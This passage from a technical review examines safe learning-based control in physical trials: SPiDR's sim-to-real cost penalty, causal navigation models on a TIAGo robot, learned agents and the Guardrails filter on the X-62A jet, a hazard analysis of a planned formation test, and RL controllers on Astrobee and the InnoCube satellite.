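The learners in all three studies trained in simulation, usually with domain randomisation, in which the simulator varies quantities such as friction and mass from run to run. A policy trained this way meets its cost limit on average over the variations. Suppose half the simulated floors cause no falls and the other half cause 0.02 falls per trip. The average of 0.01 meets the hospital's limit, but if the real floor resembles the second half, the robot falls twice as often as the limit allows.

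As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, start from a bound on the real cost:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL / (1 − γ) × average gap

The gap is the distance between the next state the simulator predicts and the one the real robot would reach, and L is the maximum rate at which expected future cost changes with the state. With γ = 0.99 and L = 1 per metre, a gap of one millimetre per step adds about 0.1 to the bound, which is ten times the hospital's limit.

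Nobody can measure the gap between simulation and reality before the robot has moved, so SPiDR uses the disagreement among several simulators instead. At every training step, each simulator predicts the next state from the same state and action. SPiDR sums the variances of these predictions, multiplies the sum by a constant λ and adds the result to the cost. When the robot drives gently, simulators with different friction make almost the same prediction, and the penalty is small. If it brakes hard beside the stairs, the predictions spread out and the penalty grows, even if the robot falls in none of the simulators. The rest of the training stays the same, and in simulated tests eight simulators were enough to keep the cost within its limit.

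The researchers compared SPiDR with plain domain randomisation on two robots. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal, and a Unitree Go1 quadruped had to follow commands to walk and turn. They ran each policy five times on the car and ten times on the Go1. SPiDR kept the measured cost within the limit on both robots. Domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on the hardware. It also earned less reward on the car, which drove too fast and overshot the goal. On the Go1, the two methods earned similar rewards. Replacing the learning algorithm with PPO gave the same pattern.

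A simple alternative to SPiDR's penalty is to train with a stricter safety limit than the real one. On the car, this reduced the safety cost, but not enough to meet the real limit. Even a training limit of zero was not enough, and the learner could not meet that limit in training. A stricter limit also makes the policy equally cautious everywhere, while SPiDR's penalty applies mainly where the simulators disagree.

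#### Where SPiDR fell short

The theorem holds only if λ is large enough, and how large depends on the unknown gap. As and colleagues recommend choosing a range in simulation, starting with the largest value on the real robot, and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the limit. If the largest value is high enough, the first deployment is safe, and later ones only recover performance. But the final setting comes from trials on the hardware. Each reduction moves the robot closer to the limit, and five or ten runs are too few to be sure that it is still within the limit.

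Disagreement between the simulators is also a poor guide to errors they all share. If every simulator limits a slip to one metre, their predictions will be close even for a floor on which the robot would slide two. The proof excludes this case by assuming that reality lies close to the mixture of simulators. Widening the range of variation may not fix the problem. When the researchers varied the simulated car's throttle over a range four times as wide, a policy trained with plain domain randomisation still broke the limit in a more realistic simulator.

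For the Go1, the cost was one for every time step in which any joint was in the outer part of its range. This protects the robot's legs, which can strike each other, but does not measure falls or danger to bystanders. In a separate comparison with RAMU, an earlier robust method, the SPiDR robot never fell, while the RAMU robot followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. However, RAMU was trained without domain randomisation, which As and colleagues suggest is the main reason it failed.

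### Competence in a corridor

Most physical trials of causal models have addressed questions other than safe decision-making. In *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?*, Liang, Mitrevski and colleagues (2026) had a TIAGo, a wheeled service robot, patrol corridors. They compared nav2, its standard navigation software, with nav2 plus a causal model of how competent the robot would look to a person.

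The model is a causal Bayesian network trained on data from a virtual environment in which people rated a simulated robot. It divides the robot's movement into eight-second windows and describes each one by the change in distance to the goal, the change in heading error, the total rotation and the initial orientation. From these it calculates the probability that a person would call the robot competent. When that probability is too low for the command nav2 has chosen, the program looks for a velocity command with a higher probability.

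The researchers first used the model to judge recorded drives, and labelled some of the windows themselves. The two sets of labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance alone would produce agreement on half the windows, for instance, a kappa of 0.88 means agreement on 94% of them. Predicted competence was also higher on more direct paths and lower on paths with unnecessary turning. This is a good result for a model that learned from a virtual robot and was not retrained.

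When the model adjusted the robot's commands, the robot did better at corners and around obstacles, in both predicted competence and the navigation measures. The model helped little on easy routes, where nav2 was already close to the best possible. The rise in predicted competence is weak evidence by itself, because the program chose commands to raise it. The navigation measures are more independent, though they overlap with the model's inputs.

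#### Why competence is not safety

None of the model's four inputs is a distance to a wall, a step or a person. A robot that drives straight and fast along the lane beside the stairwell therefore looks competent by the model's criteria, however close it comes to the edge, because it makes steady progress, faces its goal and doesn't turn unnecessarily. An earlier version of the model included the position of a nearby person, but the corridor study left it out because its scenarios involved no people.

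The navigation measures have the same limitation. They cover unnecessary turning, time spent standing still, progress towards the goal and directness of the path, but not collisions. A robot that waits for a patient to pass scores worse on time spent standing still and on progress than one that squeezes by.

It is also unclear how much the causal structure contributes. The program computes the probability of competence given the variables that directly influence it, and an ordinary classifier trained on the same ratings could estimate the same probability without a causal structure. A comparison with nav2 alone can show that monitoring competence helps, but it can't show whether causal reasoning contributes to the improvement.

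### Forecasting crowds

*A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Castri, Beraldo and Bellotto, 2026) also uses a TIAGo and reports a measure more closely related to safety. The robot chooses a route through a building by predicting where people will gather. In its causal graph, time and place determine how crowded a spot is. Crowds and unexpected obstacles slow the robot, and its speed affects how quickly the battery drains.

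A program learned this graph from two hours of simulated driving. The researchers then keep the arrows fixed and update only the probabilities from a short period of observation in the new building. They assume that crowds slow a robot down everywhere, while the places where crowds form differ from one building to the next. The planner gives each stretch of a route a cost:

cost = length + 10 × expected crowd density + 5 × expected battery use

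If the battery is ignored, a 20-metre corridor with an expected 1.5 people per square metre has a total penalty of 35, and a 30-metre detour with an expected 0.1 people per square metre has a total penalty of 31, so the robot takes the detour.

In simulation, the researchers compared this planner with one that takes the shortest path and another that also keeps its distance from people. Each planner had 200 trials in each of four scenarios. Two scenarios were set in an airport, after two minutes of observation there, although the graph came from a different place. In all four, the causal planner completed more tasks than the other two and entered people's personal space less often. Castri and colleagues then took the robot to a real poster session and a social event, and report that it completed its navigation tasks safely and outperformed a non-causal alternative.

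Keeping away from people reduces opportunities for collisions, so this trial is more relevant to safety than the corridor study. But the crowd forecast hardly needs causal reasoning. The planner uses the expected crowd density under do(T = t), where T is the time of day. Nothing in the graph influences the time, so setting it to three o'clock gives the same prediction as observing that it is three o'clock. A table of average crowds by place and hour would produce the same detours.

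The battery forecast is a better example. Obstacles slow the robot and drain its battery, so they confound the effect of speed on battery use. The program corrects for this with the same backdoor adjustment as for the hospital's slip log. In simulations with five different obstacle rates, it predicted battery use better than a network without the adjustment. A forecasting error could leave a robot stranded but is unlikely to injure anyone.

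The fixed graph also limits what the robot can predict. Castri and colleagues acknowledge that the graph would need relearning if people began to obstruct the robot on purpose. They describe crowds as affecting the robot's speed but not being affected by the robot, so the model can't predict whether a patient near the stairwell would step backwards as the robot approached.

### Harm, baselines and the missing combination

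| Trial | Comparison on hardware | Outcomes measured on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, drone | Same filter, other training | Return, roughness |
| Yang and colleagues, humanoid | Training without the barrier | Obstacles avoided and stairs climbed, without rates |
| Wu and colleagues, quadruped | Four learners without a filter | Success, and falls, exits and collisions together |
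| As and colleagues, car and quadruped | Domain randomisation, a stricter limit (car), RAMU (quadruped) | Reward, cost, falls (quadruped) |
| Liang and colleagues, service robot | Standard navigation | Predicted competence, path quality |
| Castri and colleagues, service robot | Non-causal navigation | Task success, distance from people, computing time |

Wu and colleagues measured harm most directly, because each violation was a fall, an exit from the field or a collision that the robot caused. Their robot also faced an opponent trying to provoke these failures, whereas the obstacles in most laboratory trials stand still. SPiDR's trials were the next most direct, measuring harm with a cost function that the designers had fixed in advance.

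The most informative baselines were simple methods that might have worked as well as the ones being studied. In the Crazyflie study, a penalised policy did nearly as well on the drone. In the SPiDR study, setting a stricter limit failed on the car. The causal trials used capable navigation software as their baseline, but it lacked the people's ratings or the crowd observations that the causal model had, so any improvement could have come from the extra information. To isolate the effect of the causal graph, the researchers would have to give both robots the same data and let only one of them use the graph.

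None of the six trials combined all three types of method. The first four combined reinforcement learning with a filter or a cost limit, without a causal model. The two service robots used causal models with conventional planners, but had no learned driving policy or formally specified safety layer.

In such a trial, engineers could run the same learned policy behind two shields, one built from the raw slip rates in the hospital's log and the other from those rates adjusted for wet floors. With the same 8% threshold, the first shield would permit only fast mode and the second only slow mode, so about 120 trips with each on a flat test floor would probably be enough to show the difference.

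## Flight tests, orbital tests and systems in service

Since December 2022, the US Air Force Test Pilot School has let learned programs fly the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that the school uses to test experimental flight controls. Failures are more dangerous in a fighter jet than in a laboratory robot, which can usually fall, stop or bump into something without hurting anyone.

### Learned agents on the X-62A

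The programs, called agents, came from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which DARPA, the US defence research agency, began in 2019. ACE used dogfighting, or combat between aircraft within sight of each other, to study whether pilots could trust a machine to fly. In August 2020 its best agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the first real flights, in which agents from four organisations flew the X-62A against simulated opponents. The programme manager reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results. In September 2023 the agents flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot.

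The agents learned to dogfight by trial and error in simulation. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, those simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure, so an agent could have learned to win with a manoeuvre that would damage a real jet. The team added such rules before the live flights. It also began the dogfights with defensive manoeuvres and later let the agents attack. The results are classified, so outsiders can't tell how well the agents fought.

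The learned agents flew under a system of "safety trips" that was proven in the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 quantities, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the jet and gives control to a safety pilot. This is runtime assurance by switching, and it works the same way whatever program is flying. The school left the system unchanged for the learned agents, and its chief test pilot said that every test had therefore been no riskier than normal F-16 flying. The trips also made development faster. An official quoted by AFRL, the Air Force Research Laboratory, said the team could update an agent and fly it again within hours without running into airworthiness problems.

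The pilots were the last safeguard and could disengage the agent independently, but Aerospace America reports that the two pilots aboard each flight never had to take over. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, counts 21 test flights in total, while Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 21 before the dogfights began. Even if a single agent had flown all 21, the absence of takeovers would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a takeover rate of up to 13% of flights. The agent was not the same throughout, because the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights.

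A flight without a takeover may still have included a safety trip, and the Air Force and DARPA announcements do not report how many trips occurred, so it is unclear how far the agents stayed within the limits on their own. According to a DARPA video described in Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024), the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight, but this describes the aircraft with all its protections. The pilots can also provide only limited protection. Kohler reports that the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds from a collision, which leaves a pilot very little time to notice and correct a mistake.

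*X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026 agents used a live infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights. A parallel series tested an agent from an outside supplier and "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by the user. The announcement, EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, gives no results for the rules. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit. A pilot in the cockpit could return to human control with a switch. The commandant of the Test Pilot School had said in April 2024 that there was no way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

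### The Guardrails flights

In September 2024 the X-62A also carried a safety filter with a proof behind it. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes the filter, called Guardrails, which combines a barrier function with a backup manoeuvre. The manoeuvre here is a level 180-degree turn, and h is the smallest margin to any limit if the aircraft began it now. The command sent to the aircraft is then a mixture:

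u = (1 − λ) u_pilot + λ u_backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

Far from the limits, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. At h = 0, λ is one and the backup turn takes over. The constant β determines how late control shifts to the backup turn, and the pilot and the backup turn have equal shares when βh is about 0.7. Unlike the quadratic program of an ordinary barrier filter, this formula requires no optimisation and no slopes of h, which take a lot of computation for an aircraft model with eight state variables. The theorem guarantees that the modelled aircraft stays within its limits for essentially any pilot commands if it starts from a state in which the backup turn works.

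Over five flights, a pilot tried to break limits on load factor, altitude and position. The load factor, the force on the aircraft and its pilot as a multiple of gravity, had to stay between 0.2 and 4 g, and the altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The aircraft was also not allowed to cross a virtual boundary on the map. In one test of combined limits, Guardrails banked the jet to 75 degrees and flew it along the boundary while the pilot tried to roll towards it. Level flight at that angle requires a load factor of 1/cos 75°, or about 3.9 g, so the boundary and the load limit together left almost no choice of manoeuvre.

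The aircraft passed all 14 test points and never crossed an altitude limit or the boundary. Its load factor exceeded the limit by fractions of a g, because guardrails capped the commanded load factor on the assumption that the actual load factor would not overshoot it. The paper suggests adding a margin below the limit or modeling the actuators better. The jet also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, because control shifted rapidly between the pilot and the backup turn. Giving the backup a larger share of control would reduce the bobbing, but the designers wanted the pilot to keep some control.

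#### What a pilot's commands can test

The theorem does not depend on who supplies the commands, and a pilot who deliberately tries to exceed the limits is a demanding test. The flights are therefore good evidence that the filter works on a real jet, apart from the overshoots. They do not show how a learned agent would fly with the filter active.

It is unclear whether the agent could still do its task with the filter in place. In the Crazyflie trials, a policy trained without its filter flew roughly because it kept commanding actions that the filter had to correct, and the bobbing near the altitude limits suggests that an agent could have similar trouble here. An agent might also learn to exploit the filter's weak points during training. If slightly exceeding the load limit wins more dogfights, for example, it may learn to do so every time.

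The limits in these flights were also stationary. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) designed a barrier filter that avoids another aircraft and a boundary at the same time, but they tested it only in simulation. Their proof assumes that the aircraft can carry out any command, however extreme. They tuned the filter so that its commands stayed reasonable in the simulations, but had no guarantee that they always would. Guardrails avoids this weakness because its backup turn is designed to stay within what the aircraft can do, but it would need a different backup manoeuvre to avoid a moving aircraft.

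### Hazards outside the filter

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) examines a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. A neural network trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO) would fly an aircraft into formation behind a piloted leader, while a barrier filter kept the two aircraft apart and inside the test range. The trailing aircraft would be either the X-62A or a Learjet with similar safety trips, and it would carry a safety pilot.

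The researchers listed the possible losses and hazards before anyone built the system. For each signal between components, they then asked what would happen if it was wrong, missing, badly timed or of the wrong duration. They identified six hazards:

- coming too close to another aircraft or the ground;
- losing control;
- leaving the permitted airspace;
- manoeuvring too hard for the pilot or the structure;
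- losing the test data;
- failing to carry out the planned operations.

The filter protects against collisions with the leader and against leaving the airspace. The safety trips monitor quantities such as speed and load factor, which relate to the risks of losing control and manoeuvring too hard. A recorder is needed to guard against losing test data, and a filter that intervenes too often may increase that risk.

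Some causes also disable the filter's protection. Hobbs and colleagues link the loss of GPS to both of the hazards that the filter is supposed to prevent. The filter calculates the distance to the leader from position reports, so if a report is wrong by 100 metres, the filter will maintain the wrong distance. The researchers therefore require both aircraft to check that each reported value is reasonable, and the wingman to follow a contingency plan if it is not. They note that writing those plans is a substantial task. Icing and the leader's jet wash (the turbulent air behind its engines) make the filter's equations wrong by changing how the aircraft responds.

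The theorem requires a safe starting state, but the crew may have to enter a new boundary into the system during the flight. If the aircraft is about to cross that boundary, no command can prevent the violation. The analysis led the team to require a check when the crew enters the boundary, with a warning to the pilot before it reaches the filter.

The researchers use a further group of rules, which they call soft safety constraints, in training to encourage the network to fly in ways that are safer for the test. Neither the filter nor the safety trips enforce these rules. Under one, the aircraft should stay at least 50 feet from the path the leader has flown in the last minute, to avoid its jet wash. Passing through the wash quickly may be harmless, but staying in it may not be. Under another, the aircraft should fly no higher than the leader when the two are close, so that the safety pilot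 can see the leader. If the network breaks this rule, the filter will not correct it, and the safety pilot, who is supposed to catch the filter's mistakes, may lose sight of the leader and could hit it. Hobbs and colleagues have the safety pilot monitor these rules and decide when to intervene, and they require that the pilot be told that the filter does not enforce them.

### Astrobee on the space station

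In 2025 two learned controllers flew in space without a pilot on board to take over. The first controlled Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres wide that uses electric fans to move around inside the International Space Station. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues believe their test on 27 May was the first use of reinforcement learning to control a free-flying robot in space (*Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*, 2025).

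The policy was trained with PPO in simulated weightlessness. It used the robot's velocities and its errors in position and orientation to choose a force and a torque. The reward increased when the errors shrank and decreased when the robot moved fast. The simulator varied the target position and orientation and, in some experiments, the robot's mass. On the real robot, the policy replaced only the part of NASA's software that calculates forces and torques, while the software that estimates position stayed the same.

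NASA's standard controller was more accurate than the learned policy. In a simulated undocking, it brought the robot closer to the target, while the policy made the robot overshoot slightly and turn noticeably away from the intended orientation. On the ground, the team tested the policy on an identical robot floating on air bearings over a granite table. The robot drifted sideways during a 30-centimetre move but still met Astrobee's definition of success.

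The test on the station lasted about seven minutes and included eight manoeuvres. The policy undocked the robot, turned it both ways and moved it forward, but its first attempt to dock failed. When the position error exceeded a threshold, the software switched to the standard controller, which held the robot in place. A human operator then started a second attempt, and the robot docked even though the ground lost the signal during the approach. One failure in eight manoeuvres gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 53% for the failure rate, so the test shows that the policy can fly the robot but doesn't establish how reliably.

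The automatic switch is more informative than the success rate because a real, unplanned failure triggered it. Chapin and colleagues could not determine the cause, but they suspect that the robot misjudged its position. If so, the switch had a weakness, because the standard controller relies on the same position estimate. Holding still was enough this time, but a larger error could have affected both controllers, much as a loss of GPS would affect the filter in Have Leash.

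### LeLaR on the InnoCube satellite

The other controller turned InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite that went into orbit in January 2025. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained this controller, a neural network, to point the satellite in a chosen direction by changing the speeds of three reaction wheels. When a motor speeds up one of these wheels, the satellite turns the other way. They trained the network entirely in simulation, varying the satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15% around each axis and adding noise and disturbances.

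Shortly before launch, the engineers learned that the satellite might measure slow wheel speeds inaccurately, so they split the network into one part for the wheels and another for magnetic coils that would keep the wheels from turning too slowly. Early tests in orbit had to fit into radio passes of at most 12 minutes. That was too short to test the coils fully, but the wheel part worked well enough alone, and the team retrained it to work without the coils. New safety requirements also limited each experiment to 15 minutes.

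Djebko and colleagues report that the controller pointed the satellite robustly in repeated manoeuvres. They compared it with InnoCube's standard controller, which sets the torque from the current pointing error and rate of turn. This is a weak baseline because engineers had tuned it by hand for a mission that could tolerate errors of 17 degrees or more. The satellite worked out its orientation by adding up its gyroscope readings, and the researchers used the same readings to score the result. If the gyroscope drifted, the satellite could slowly turn away from its target while the recorded error stayed near zero. The researchers accept this because they wanted to test the control rather than the sensors.

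A program called the Safety Cage ran alongside the network and compared the satellite's data with predefined limits. If the data went outside those limits, it switched the network off and left the satellite idle. This is an easier fallback than Astrobee's, because a satellite without active control can turn slowly for a while without hitting anything. An aircraft has no idle state, so the X-62A's safety trips have to steady the jet and then hand control to a pilot.

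### Collision avoidance in service

Automatic collision avoidance is already in service. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* calls flying into the ground the leading cause of death in F-16s, partly because hard manoeuvres can make pilots lose consciousness or become disoriented. Automatic ground collision avoidance compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain and, if it predicts a crash, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Like a predictive safety filter, it relies on a prediction and a fixed manoeuvre, but it supervises a pilot instead of a learned policy.

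Airliners commonly carry a system for avoiding collisions with other aircraft, which warns the pilots and recommends a manoeuvre but leaves the decision to them. Giving a program the authority to act is a bigger step, even in tests. Hobbs and colleagues describe an earlier formation test on the VISTA, called Have Raider, in which an automatic collision-avoidance system only recorded when it would have intervened. The safety pilot remained responsible for avoiding the other aircraft.

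Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the F-16 system has saved a number of lives. This is stronger evidence than a test flight because the pilots were flying real missions and had not staged the danger. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of crashes the system was meant to prevent but didn't. A system with ten saves has prevented 91% of such crashes if it missed one, but only half if it missed ten. False alarms also matter, since a sudden pull-up can be dangerous near another aircraft. The F-16 system's designers required that recoveries not harm the pilot or the aircraft, and Hobbs and colleagues recommend setting acceptable rates for both misses and false alarms during design.

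Calling an event a save is also a counterfactual claim that the aircraft would have crashed without the intervention. Hardly anyone would dispute that claim if the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive. But if the pilot might have been about to pull up anyway, investigators cannot tell from the log whether the event was a save or a false alarm, so the number of saves depends partly on how they judge the unclear cases.

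### Hazards nobody has specified

All these systems protect against hazards that someone specified in advance, such as the ground, another aircraft or a boundary. A general-purpose robot will take on new tasks in places its designers have never seen, so it will encounter hazards that nobody specified. If the hospital robot had arms and took spoken requests, somebody might ask it to move a chair that a patient is about to sit on, or to close a door on an oxygen tube. A safety filter that checks only for stairs and collisions would allow both actions.

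Specialists can miss hazards even in narrow, well-studied tasks. During some of the Guardrails flights, the jet lost speed rapidly. The filter enforced no limits on speed, and its model left out changes in airspeed. The paper suggests additional limits to prevent this. A safety pilot was there to respond, but a robot in a hospital ward at night may have nobody nearby.

One reply is to specify outcomes instead of causes. Hobbs and colleagues' first hazard is coming too close to something, and a filter can prevent this whether the cause is a software error or an unexpected turn by the leader. Limits on a robot's speed and grip force would likewise make many unforeseen accidents less severe. This approach works well for physical contact but does little about the chair or the oxygen tube, where the robot moves slowly and gently and the harm comes from the action's consequences for somebody else.

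Developers can also restrict the conditions in which a robot works. Have Leash would fly only by day, in good weather, with planned manoeuvres and no other traffic nearby. The researchers expected the people involved to notice if any of these conditions changed, and the pilots would then take over. This approach is practical for a delivery robot on one corridor. With a general-purpose robot, however, every restriction removes some of the generality people bought it for, and constant supervision removes much of the saving in labour.

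A more promising reply is that a robot can stop without recognising the hazard. An unusually large error triggered the switch on Astrobee, although the software had not identified why the docking was failing and the researchers did not know the cause even afterwards. A general-purpose robot could likewise stop whenever its predictions are badly wrong. However, this catches only hazards that make the robot's measurements differ sharply from its predictions. If a door closes exactly as predicted with the tube underneath it, the robot measures no such difference until the patient is in trouble.

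The robot also needs a safe way to stop. Astrobee could hover, InnoCube could drift, and a delivery robot can usually stand still in a corridor, but a robot helping a patient out of bed cannot safely freeze or let go. Its designers would have to work out a safe way to stop for each such task, which again requires them to know the tasks in advance.
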